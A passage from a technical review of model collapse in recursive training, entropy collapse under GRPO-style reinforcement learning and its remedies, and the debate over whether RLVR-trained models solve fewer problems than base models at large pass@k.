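In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 publications on model collapse and found eight definitions. Three concern the error on real data: it rises at all, rises catastrophically, or grows without limit. Four concern the outputs: their variance goes to zero, whole modes vanish or blur together, the tail disappears, or the model produces things that the real data never contained. The remaining definition is a change in the scaling law.

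The accumulated regression chain has collapsed under some of these definitions but not others. Its error is 64% higher after 100 generations, so it has collapsed if any rise in error counts. It has also collapsed if the test is losing the scaling law that real data would give. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theorem defines collapse as error growing without limit, and the chain doesn't meet that definition because its error never exceeds 1.645 times the starting value.

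Schaeffer and colleagues found a case of this disagreement. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a face generator on its own output while keeping the original photographs in the training set. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the plateau in the same figure that accumulation avoids collapse.

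The OPT-125M experiment is open to similar disagreement. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that it does not show collapse in the sense of unlimited error or a vanishing tail, because perplexity levelled off and the models increasingly wrote text to which the original model assigned high probability. They accept that it shows collapse in the sense of invented outputs. However, the shift toward high-probability text is weak evidence that the tail survived, because a model that drops rare text would show the same shift.

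Schaeffer and Koyejo, who wrote the position paper with two others, also worked on the accumulation study, so the paper isn't a neutral survey of the dispute. But its conclusion is more qualified than its title suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the most catastrophic scenarios avoidable under ordinary development practice, but they see the loss of rare data as a serious threat and want research to shift towards it.

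### Fresh real data in every round

Accumulation keeps old real data in the training set. Related theoretical work covers how much new real data a loop needs if each round otherwise uses only the latest model's output. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) study exponential families, a class of distributions, including coin flips and Gaussians, in which a few averages determine the whole distribution. The study appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026 with a fourth author, Di Sarra, according to Foffano's news article of the same name from Marsili's institute.

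If such a model learns by maximum likelihood only from its own samples, and its averages are bounded, it eventually loses all randomness, for the same reason as the counting learner. Jangjoo and colleagues show that a single outside example can prevent this, even as the number of generated examples approaches infinity.

The model receives one real example in every round. Suppose a real coin lands heads with probability *q*, and the model learns each round from *M* of its own flips plus one real flip. The real flip moves the estimate about 1/*M* of the way towards *q*, and sampling noise has about 1/*M* the variance of a single flip. As *M* grows, both effects weaken at the same rate, so a larger *M* slows the process but doesn't change where it settles.

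Preventing collapse in this sense does not mean keeping the original distribution. Jangjoo and colleagues give a formula for the long-run state, and for a fair coin with one real flip per round, it makes every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. The model never gets stuck on heads, but at any given time it may be badly wrong. With *m* real flips per round, the variance of its estimate works out as

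$$\frac{q(1-q)}{2m+1}$$

This is the variance of an estimate from 2*m* + 1 real flips alone, so accuracy depends on the number of real examples per round, not on the amount of generated data. Rare outputs need many more real examples. If an output has a true probability of 0.01 and each round includes one real example, the formula implies that the model gives that output a probability below 0.0001 about 85% of the time.

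Jangjoo and colleagues found that a prior, which pulls the parameters towards preset values, can also prevent collapse without any outside data. But the prior they tried did not stop a Poisson model, which describes counts, from going to zero, whereas adding one outside example per round did. A prior that does work also biases the result towards its preset values.

*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) proves a more general result. Models trained on mixtures of real and synthetic data converge to the true distribution if the learning method itself converges, and the proof doesn't assume any particular form for that distribution. The speed of convergence depends on the smaller of the learning method's own rate and the fraction of real data in each round. Experiments with image generators and language models agreed with this prediction.

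The fraction of real data in each new batch can determine how fast the error falls. Suppose 10% of each batch is real and the rest reproduces the current model's error. Adding the *t*-th batch to the pool multiplies the pool's error by 1 − 0.1/*t*. Over many rounds, the error falls in proportion to $t^{-0.1}$, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data. If half of each batch is real, halving the error takes four times as much data. The error goes to zero in this example because the synthetic data improves along with the model that generates it. It does not in the main result of *Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob and colleagues, where the synthetic data's error is fixed.

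### Models that learn from each other

Text on the web comes from many models, so a developer who collects it also trains on competitors' outputs. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means that the second learns from the first. They call a source *stable* if it never changes, which includes natural data and any model that has stopped updating. They say that a model collapses if the ratio of its error to the error it would have with the same amount of real data grows without limit.

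They prove that whether models collapse depends on the layout of the network. A group of updating models will collapse if no stable source reaches it, directly or through other models. So will any model that learns from such a group, even indirectly. In one of their examples, three models learn only from each other, and a fourth learns from natural data and from one of the three. The fourth also collapses, no matter what constant share of its data is natural.

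Real data helps protect a model in a single loop because it corrects the same model that generates the rest of the training set. In the example, nothing corrects the three isolated models, so their error grows each round and the fourth model inherits part of it. As in *Strong Model Collapse*, that part depends on the square of the share of data taken from the isolated models, so a model that takes 1% of its data from them inherits about one ten-thousandth of their squared error. It will collapse eventually, but that could take thousands of rounds, and the theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many.

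Training on the combined output of several models can also help. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, fine-tuned three copies of OPT-350m for 15 generations, each on a different set of science or mathematics questions. When half of the training data came from the three models' combined output, a model's loss on another's speciality fell from about 3 to about 2, matching the specialist's own loss. When all the training data was generated, their theory predicted that error would rise, and the experimental results were broadly consistent with this.

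Vu and colleagues describe the models as becoming more homogeneous, but they measured similar performance on each task, and two models can have the same loss while giving different answers. If the models did become more alike, no test of a single model would detect it, because each model's range may grow while the differences between models shrink.

### What carries over to language models

Full replacement is the least realistic scenario for language model development. Vu and colleagues reviewed companies' publications on the Llama, GPT and Phi families and found that developers reuse earlier data and add new text from the web. They think the most realistic assumption is that developers keep all their data but train on a sample of limited size. Companies have disclosed much less about their data since 2023, so the evidence comes mainly from older models.

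*SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting generated text in training data, objects that accumulation requires telling real data from synthetic data. The regression proof doesn't require this, because the model learns from the whole pool without labels marking examples as real or synthetic. A developer needs only to have kept the old data. The objection applies more strongly to schemes that add fresh real data in every round or give real data extra weight. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) starts from the harder case in which nobody can be sure of the origin of any individual example.

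The most reassuring results also assume that synthetic data is a fair random sample from the previous model. Chatbot text usually isn't, because developers have tuned the model towards certain kinds of answers, software may sample it at a reduced temperature, and people choose what to publish. These influences bias the text in consistent directions, so their effects don't average out as random errors do. *Strong Model Collapse*, which assumes a lasting mismatch between synthetic and real data, may describe such text better. Selection can also improve the data, and developers often filter synthetic text before training on it, a step these loops leave out.

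Exponential families differ from language models more than the mathematics might suggest. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large networks have far more parameters than their classical setting allows. The one-example result therefore gives reason to expect that small amounts of outside data matter, but it doesn't estimate how much a language model needs. Wu and colleagues' condition for collapse is a group of models with no path from any stable source. This could describe a closed set of models that train only on each other's answers, but it doesn't describe developers who still train on old human text.

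The share of web text that is generated is uncertain. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate of up to 40% for popular sites such as Quora. That figure is not an average for the whole web, and it doesn't give the synthetic share *s* in any model's training set, because developers filter and deduplicate the pages they collect and combine them with books, code and older crawls. Estimates also depend on the detector's errors and on whether one counts pages or words, since a page may mix human and generated sentences.

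None of these studies documents collapse in a deployed model. Their evidence comes from theory and from experimental training loops, mostly with small models. A mild loss of rare outputs would be hard to detect in a commercial system because successive versions also differ in size, architecture and fine-tuning, and outsiders have no otherwise identical model trained only on human text for comparison.

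## Why does reinforcement learning on a model's own answers lower its entropy?

In recursive training, a rare output disappears because a finite sample happens to miss it, and a large enough sample would prevent the loss. But reinforcement learning can narrow a policy even with unlimited samples. One exact step on the running example shows why.

A, B and C have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the average reward is 0.9. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which changes only the length of the step, their advantages are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.9. A language model computes a number for each option, its *logit*, and the *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to one. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, move the logits in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. For an option with probability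 $p_i$ and advantage $a_i$, the logit changes by

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\, p_i\, a_i$$

where η is the step size. The logits of A, B and C therefore move by 0.06η, 0.03η and −0.09η.

B's probability falls even though B is correct and its logit rises. Because of the rescaling, an option gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average of all the changes, which is 0.036η here. With η = 1, the new probabilities are 0.614, 0.298 and 0.088. Entropy falls by about 0.024η.

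A and B have the same advantage, but the model produces A twice as often, so A's logit rises twice as much. This widens A's lead and gives it a larger share of the next update. If small steps continue until C falls to 1%, A has about 79% and B about 20%. By the time C reaches 0.1%, A has 91% and B has 9%. Entropy is then 0.31 nats, compared with 0.64 if training had removed C without changing the ratio of A to B. Reducing C from 1% to 0.1% takes about nine times as long as reducing it to 1%, because the advantage of a correct answer equals the remaining probability of a wrong one, so learning slows as mistakes become rarer.

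### The covariance rule

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a general formula for the change in entropy after a small policy-gradient step:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim p}\big(\log p(y),\; p(y)\,a(y)\big)$$

The covariance is positive when the options that are already likely get the larger logit increases. In the running example it is 0.024, which matches the direct calculation.

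Entropy can also rise. If only B were correct, the advantages would be −0.3, 0.7 and −0.3, the covariance would be −0.057, and the first step would raise entropy by 0.057η. Reinforcement learning therefore lowers entropy mainly on questions the model already tends to get right.

Cui and colleagues tested the formula by training Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model, and treating each complete answer as one option. The covariance closely followed the drop in entropy at each step. It started large and then shrank, but it stayed positive, so entropy kept falling. It was also higher on easy questions than on hard ones. The formula is only approximate for real models because its derivation assumes that training can change every logit separately, whereas a neural network shares its parameters across all contexts.

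### Does accuracy cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve that relates a model's accuracy *R* on test problems to its entropy *H*:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the training data. $e^H$ is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy, so accuracy rises linearly as this effective number of choices falls. A drop in entropy from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the effective number from 1.65 to 1.11 and raises accuracy by 0.54*a*. The remaining drop to zero adds only 0.11*a* and brings accuracy to its maximum of *b* − *a*.

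They trained eleven base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. The same form of curve fitted all the runs, and its constants changed smoothly with model size. GRPO and two other algorithms gave the same constants on Qwen2.5-7B. By fitting the curve to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, they predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point.

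The law applies to runs without any method for preserving entropy. Cui and colleagues don't consider it universal, because other research found different patterns with other models or with data not generated by the current policy. The close fit also doesn't show that a model must lose entropy to become more accurate. Both quantities change quickly at first and slowly later, so a smooth curve could relate them even if neither caused the other.

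Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found evidence that a model need not lose entropy to gain accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level, while accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition continued to rise, ending at 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for ordinary GRPO. The law may therefore describe how unmodified training tends to proceed, but developers can change the relationship.

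### The optimum and the path to it

The narrowing in the running example could come from the goal of training or from the steps training takes to reach it. If the goal is only to maximize average reward, every mixture of A and B that excludes C is equally good, because each earns a reward of 1. How much of B remains then depends on the steps training takes.

Adding a KL penalty makes the goal more specific. Training then maximizes the average reward minus β times KL(π‖π_ref), with the same symbols as in DPO. The best possible policy is

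$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Since A and B earn the same reward, the exponential multiplies both by the same factor, and their ratio stays at 2 to 1 for any β. With β = 0.1, C's probability falls to about five in a million, and A and B have two thirds and one third. Among the correct answers, this optimum is exactly as diverse as the base model.

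*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless argues that the objective itself causes the loss of diversity. They call a policy diverse only if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability. If the base model produces an algebraic proof a thousand times less often than an equally correct geometric one, the optimal policy does too, whatever the value of β. Where rewards differ even slightly, the optimal policy can be much narrower than the base model. With β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, if one answer earns 0.1 more reward than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is about $10^{43}$ times higher than in the base model.

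*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the same formula as proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model can produce keeps some probability. Both readings follow from the formula. But an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never appear in practice, so a guarantee of nonzero probability does little to ensure that users would see diverse answers.

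The optimum can't explain why B loses ground to A in the example, because in the optimum it doesn't. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, instead examine the path. They derive how the ratio of two answers changes under continuous policy-gradient training on the average reward:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

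For A and B, the right-hand side starts at 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03 and grows relative to the remaining advantage as A pulls ahead. Sinha and colleagues conclude that maximizing average reward makes collapse unavoidable, whatever the exploration strategy, regularization or optimization algorithm.

This conclusion is too broad. If every answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the ratio doesn't change. The collapse also depends on the algorithm, not only on the goal. The *natural policy gradient* measures the size of a step by the change in probabilities rather than in logits, and it changes each logit in proportion to its advantage alone. In the example, the logits of A and B would both rise by 0.1η, so their ratio would stay at 2 to 1 while C disappeared. Cui and colleagues note that developers rarely use this method for language models because it takes too much computation.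 The equation therefore describes the usual kind of training well.

A KL penalty also changes the path, because it pulls the ratio of A to B back towards 2 to 1, but a weak penalty does so very slowly. If β is 0.001 and C has fallen to 1%, the reward still pushes the ratio up about 25 times as strongly as the penalty pulls it back. The penalty's pull becomes stronger than the reward's push only after C has nearly vanished and B has become much rarer. A developer who stops training before then will get a policy narrower than the optimum.

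In practice, the penalty may not lead to that optimum. GRPO estimates the KL divergence from sampled answers and differentiates the estimate directly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that this estimate is correct on average but its gradient is not, because the calculation ignores how a parameter change affects which answers the model samples. GRPO therefore doesn't optimize the stated goal exactly. In the paper's experiments with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, putting a suitable estimate into the reward instead gave the correct gradient and better results, both on mathematics and on science questions from outside the training data.

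Researchers also disagree about whether the direction of the KL divergence causes the narrowing. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute GRPO's collapse to the direction KL(π‖π_ref), which they say tends to favour a single mode. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that other measures of divergence could prevent the loss of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the tendency appears when a model is too simple to represent its target, as when a single Gaussian has to match two separate peaks. A language model can represent several modes, so either direction can have a diverse or a narrow optimum, depending on the rewards, the reference model and β. Their argument concerns the optimum, so the direction could still affect a training run that doesn't reach it.

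### Changing the reward

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each answer's reward by its share of the sampled group. Suppose A and B are correct, C is wrong, and ten draws contain six A, three B and one C. Each A then gets a reward of 1.67, each B gets 3.33 and C gets 0. Training now reinforces the rarer correct answer more strongly, and it settles where A and B are equally likely. In tests on a grid with several equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region despite an entropy bonus, while the modified version covered all of them. The modified version's distance from the ideal distribution was about a tenth of GRPO's in the two-dimensional grid, but only 29% smaller in four dimensions.

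The method requires a test for whether two answers are the same. This is simple on a grid. In mathematics, strategies A and B end in the same result, so counting final results would group them together and leave the imbalance between them unchanged.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward so that the optimum is diverse. They pick the correct answer that is most likely under the reference model and give every other correct answer a bonus of β times the difference in log probability between the two. In the example, B gets an extra β × log 2, which makes its optimal probability equal to A's. They report gains in both diversity and quality on language tasks and molecule design. Since the bonus applies to individual texts, it favours unlikely wording as well as unlikely strategies, and a correct answer with clumsy phrasing would get a higher reward than a well-written one.

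### What speeds up or slows down the fall

The exact step leaves out much of how GRPO works. Developers usually have the model write a batch of answers and then update it several times on that batch. The first update changes the model, so the remaining updates are *off-policy*: they use answers written by an earlier version of the model. GRPO tracks the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. Under the usual settings, GRPO stops reinforcing a token with a positive advantage once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and stops penalizing a token with a negative advantage once the ratio drops below 0.8.

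The upper limit mainly affects rare tokens. Training stops raising the probability of a token that starts at 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, but a token that starts at 0.9 can't reach its limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. The limit therefore slows the growth of unusual but successful choices, but not of common ones. The lower limit protects rare tokens in failed answers from falling further.

Jin and colleagues varied both clipping limits, with four updates per batch. Ordinary GRPO ended with an entropy of 0.018. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 gave 0.54. Loosening the lower limit to 0.72 gave 0.016, and tightening it to 0.88 gave 0.047. Entropy was 0.067 without any clipping, so the default limits together lowered it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also finds that the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces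 it, and recommends tightening the lower limit to prevent collapse.

More updates per batch strengthen whichever trend in entropy the limits produce. With the default limits, entropy was 0.118 after training with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. With the raised upper limit, entropy increased during training, and it increased faster with more updates. Additional updates raised the reward on training questions but improved average accuracy on the mathematics tests by less than one percentage point.

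Less varied training questions also led to lower entropy. Jin and colleagues built smaller training sets by picking questions either at random or from clusters of similar questions. Smaller sets gave lower entropy, and clustered sets gave lower entropy than random sets of the same size in all but one case. But a model trained on 616 clustered questions did about as well as one trained on all 17,000, so low entropy after training on little data doesn't show that the training failed.

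One study identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of entropy collapse. A positive advantage raises the sampled token's probability at the expense of the alternatives. Because the model samples likely tokens most often, these updates tend to make likely tokens even more likely. Negative advantages tend to shift probability away from likely tokens. Training only on tokens with positive or zero advantages gave an entropy of 0.015, compared with 0.88 when training only on tokens with negative or zero advantages.

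The running example suggests that this explanation is incomplete. In an exact step, draws of A and B together move the three logits by 0.006η, 0.003η and −0.009η. Draws of C move them nine times as far in the same direction, by 0.054η, 0.027η and −0.081η. Entropy would therefore fall whether the step used only the draws of A and B or only the draws of C. The large difference in the experiment probably comes from things the exact step leaves out, such as small groups of answers, repeated updates on one batch and the way GRPO weights easy and hard questions.

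### Methods for controlling entropy

The simplest remedy is to raise the upper limit to 1.28, a change that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025 with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. In tests by Cui and colleagues, this raised the average score over seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6 to 38.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8 to 47.2 for Qwen2.5-32B. After an early improvement, however, training became unstable, and accuracy levelled off and then declined.

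Cui and colleagues developed two methods that act directly on the covariance. For each token in a batch, they take the amount by which its log probability exceeds the batch average and multiply it by the amount by which its advantage exceeds the batch average. A few tokens have much higher values than the rest. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average value of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. *Clip-Cov* leaves a small random share of the high-value tokens out of the update. *KL-Cov* keeps the highest-value tokens in the update but penalizes moving their probabilities away from those of the model that generated the batch.

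Clip-Cov raised the average score to 40.4 for the smaller model and 50.3 for the larger one, and KL-Cov raised it to 40.6 and 52.2. After entropy levelled off under plain GRPO, it was still more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. The methods affected only 0.02% to 0.2% of tokens, so a model's entropy seems to depend heavily on a small number of token choices. However, Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the level of entropy they maintained and accuracy.

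An *entropy bonus* adds a multiple of the policy's entropy to the training objective. It is standard in other areas of reinforcement learning, but Cui and colleagues found it hard to tune for language models. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept it stable without improving accuracy over the other settings. A KL penalty towards the original model also stabilized entropy, but it reduced accuracy.

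Jin and colleagues used a bonus with an adjustable weight to hold entropy at its starting level. The weight goes up a little after each step in which entropy is below a chosen threshold and down after each step in which it isn't, and the bonus applies only below the threshold. Their own method, *positive-advantage reweighting*, similarly makes tokens with positive advantages count for less when entropy is too low and more when it is too high.

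They compared these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The accuracy figures in the table are averages over 64 attempts per problem. The mathematics column covers five benchmarks, and the coding column covers LiveCodeBench. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 20.4% on the mathematics benchmarks and 3.6% on LiveCodeBench.

| Training method | Entropy | Mathematics (%) | Coding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
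| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 7.9 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 12.4 |
| Raised upper limit | 0.539 | 44.0 | 5.9 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 7.9 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 7.6 |
| Adaptive bonus, threshold at starting entropy | 0.309 | 45.4 | 6.3 |
| Positive-advantage reweighting, threshold 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Only positive or zero advantages | 0.015 | 42.3 | 10.9 |
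| Only negative or zero advantages | 0.884 | 42.7 | 3.6 |

All the dedicated remedies kept entropy at least ten times as high as it was under GRPO with four updates, but the best one improved the mathematics score by only 0.7 points. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which had given clear gains on the general Qwen2.5 models, gave none here. Jin and colleagues also tried discarding a few random tokens with positive advantages, which did about as well as Clip-Cov, with a mathematics score of 44.9%. Choosing tokens by their covariance may therefore matter less than weakening some of the positive updates. Small differences in this table could also be due to chance, because the AIME benchmarks are small.

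*CE-GPPO* (2025) restores some of the influence of tokens that clipping would exclude. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) proves that a higher sampling temperature during training pushes entropy up when a policy is close to collapse.

Attempts to prevent entropy collapse can easily push entropy too high. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), Verma describes training a language model to answer questions by using a search engine, with one or a few graphics processors. In the first version, entropy collapsed at around step 30. In the second and third, it exploded instead, and in the fourth, raising the upper clipping limit alone wasn't enough. The fifth used Clip-Cov, and its entropy swung up and down by decreasing amounts. This is a single project, but the larger studies also found that entropy can respond sharply to small changes in the settings.

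### When lower entropy helps

Lowering entropy can raise accuracy even without a reward. In the running example, reducing the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 98% because the model was already more likely to be right than wrong. If A were wrong and B and C were correct, the same change would lower accuracy from 40% to 22%. Cui and colleagues interpret the high covariance early in training as a sign that the model's more probable answers tend to be the better ones at that stage, so strengthening them is fairly safe.

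Jin and colleagues' coding results are the strongest evidence in these experiments that low entropy can accompany better performance. They trained only on mathematics, yet GRPO with four updates scored 12.4% on LiveCodeBench, about twice as high as the run with the raised upper limit. Over the course of training, entropy and average coding accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.89, compared with correlations between −0.15 and 0.42 on the mathematics benchmarks. These results don't prove that lower entropy caused the better coding scores, because the settings that changed entropy also changed what the models learned.

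A method intended to encourage exploration gave a similar result. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a bonus to the advantage of tokens at points where the model is uncertain, because attempts to check earlier work and words that connect steps of reasoning tend to occur there. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, it lowered entropy slightly further than GRPO did, to 0.017, but had the second-highest mathematics score, 45.5%. Entropy probably fell further because the bonus reinforces whichever token the model happened to choose at an uncertain point, which makes the model more likely to choose it again.

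Average accuracy can hide other harms, including any loss of problems that a model solves only after many attempts. Jin and colleagues found that training also harmed the model's calibration. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave clearly higher average token probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap, so the model became more confident in its mistakes and its probabilities became a weaker guide to which answers were right. A negative entropy bonus, which speeds up collapse, made this worse, and a positive one reduced it. They call the link between entropy collapse and poorer calibration a potential correlation, but their evidence is stronger than a comparison of unrelated models would give, because they changed the bonus deliberately and calibration changed with it in both directions.

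## Given many attempts, does the trained model solve fewer problems than its base model?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually raises a model's accuracy on its first attempt. It also lowers entropy, so further attempts may add less than they did before training, and the base model may catch up as the number of attempts grows. In a *crossover*, the trained model has a higher pass@k than the base model at small *k* but a lower one at large *k*. *DeepSeekMath* reported signs of a crossover in one model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for crossovers across many models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, and their results became the main evidence in a dispute over whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems.

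### The first broad comparison

Yue and colleagues compared openly available models with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. Most of the mathematics tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. These tests covered six benchmarks, with 128 to 1,024 answers per problem. Other tests covered coding and questions about images. Base and trained models received the same prompts, without worked examples, and both ran at a temperature of 0.6.

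The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same on coding and image questions.

They concluded that RLVR helps a model find solutions more reliably but adds none that the base model couldn't already produce. On the AIME 2024 competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. On about fifty consecutive coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those. For two AIME problems, they also found that the base model gave the trained model's answers about as high a probability as its own more typical answers, but two problems are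 little evidence for a claim about all of a model's reasoning.

By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from the larger DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved considerably more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues infer that a stronger teacher can supply reasoning the student lacked, whereas RLVR can only reinforce what a model already produces.

They also ran their own training on Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, and measured how the scores changed over time. All figures are percentages.

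| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@1, new Omni-MATH problems | pass@256, new Omni-MATH problems | pass@256, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

Longer training kept improving the first attempt while coverage fell. But after 150 steps, the trained model was less than one point behind the base model on Omni-MATH and still ahead on MATH500. Of the six training algorithms Yue and colleagues compared, all slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts on MATH500, and three beat it on the new Omni-MATH problems, by at most 0.6 points. Base models therefore win at large *k* less consistently than Yue and colleagues claim in their summary.

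Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but the base model's was still higher. A higher temperature also makes wrong answers more likely. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

### Lucky guesses and reliability

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniform guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that base models often reach correct answers through wrong or incomplete reasoning, which pass@k wrongly credits. It proposes CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning before it) are correct. Wen, Liu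 and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO beat its base model at every *k* up to 1,024.

They also prove that rewarding correct answers favours correct reasoning, provided that correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose 20% of attempts reason correctly, and 90% of these get the right answer, compared with 10% of the rest. The average reward is 0.26. In a large group, GRPO gives attempts with correct reasoning an average advantage of +1.46 and the others −0.36. But the proof assumes the group is large enough to include both kinds of attempt, so it doesn't cover problems whose correct solutions are so rare that the group contains none. These problems determine pass@k at large *k*.

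Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some solutions themselves. They picked school mathematics problems that a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On hard AIME problems, they found a sound solution from the base model in five of six clear cases. Base models also overtook the trained ones in coding, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely. Guessing can therefore explain some of the crossovers but probably not all.

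A judge's errors also add up over many attempts. If 10% of attempts reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of those, the chance that it wrongly accepts at least one in 1,024 attempts is 87%. A judge that requires complete reasoning may also reject brief but valid solutions, which would lower the measured score of a base model that has never learned to write out every step.

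Dragoi and colleagues' Cover@τ, which counts only the problems solved in at least a share τ of attempts, needs no judge. It is closely related to pass@k:

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\mathrm{Cover@}\tau\; d\tau$$

Pass@*k* is a weighted average of Cover@τ, the share of problems a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts, over all thresholds τ. At *k* = 1, every threshold has the same weight. At *k* = 128, 72% of the weight is on thresholds below 0.01, and almost none is above 0.05. A trained model can therefore score higher than its base model at *k* = 1 but lower at *k* = 128 if it solves more problems at least 20% of the time but fewer at least 1% of the time. Which threshold matters more depends on the use, because one success in 128 attempts is enough if a program can check every attempt but nearly worthless if nobody can tell which attempt is right.

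### Testing whether a crossover is real

Another reply is that earlier training runs were too short. ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for unusually long across several domains, argues that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Yue and colleagues' 450-step runs lost coverage as training continued, but they were much shorter than ProRL's and used only mathematics.

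*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested ProRL and other public models and questioned whether the published crossovers were statistically sound. Both sides of the dispute had relied on curves that visibly cross. Estimates at neighbouring values of *k* reuse the same answers, so chance errors move whole stretches of a curve together. A crossover also requires the trained model to lead at small *k* and the base model to lead at large *k*, and separate error bars at each *k* don't test both conditions jointly.

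Yang therefore worked with the difference between the two models on the same problems:

$$D(k) = \mathrm{pass@}k_{\text{trained}} - \mathrm{pass@}k_{\text{base}}$$

To see how much chance could change this curve, he simulated thousands of variations, giving each problem a random weight that stayed the same at every *k*. He used these to build a band that should contain the whole true curve with 95% confidence. The data support a crossover only if the band lies entirely above zero at some *k* and entirely below zero at a larger *k*.

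He first tested nine public models on 1,000 problems, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. They included the four models from the SimpleRL-Zoo project that Yue and colleagues used as their main mathematics examples. All four curves visibly crossed, between 25 and 74 attempts. Only the crossing for Qwen2.5-7B passed the test, and the upper edge of its band was less than a tenth of a percentage point below zero. After correction for the number of models tested, none of the nine had a supported crossover.

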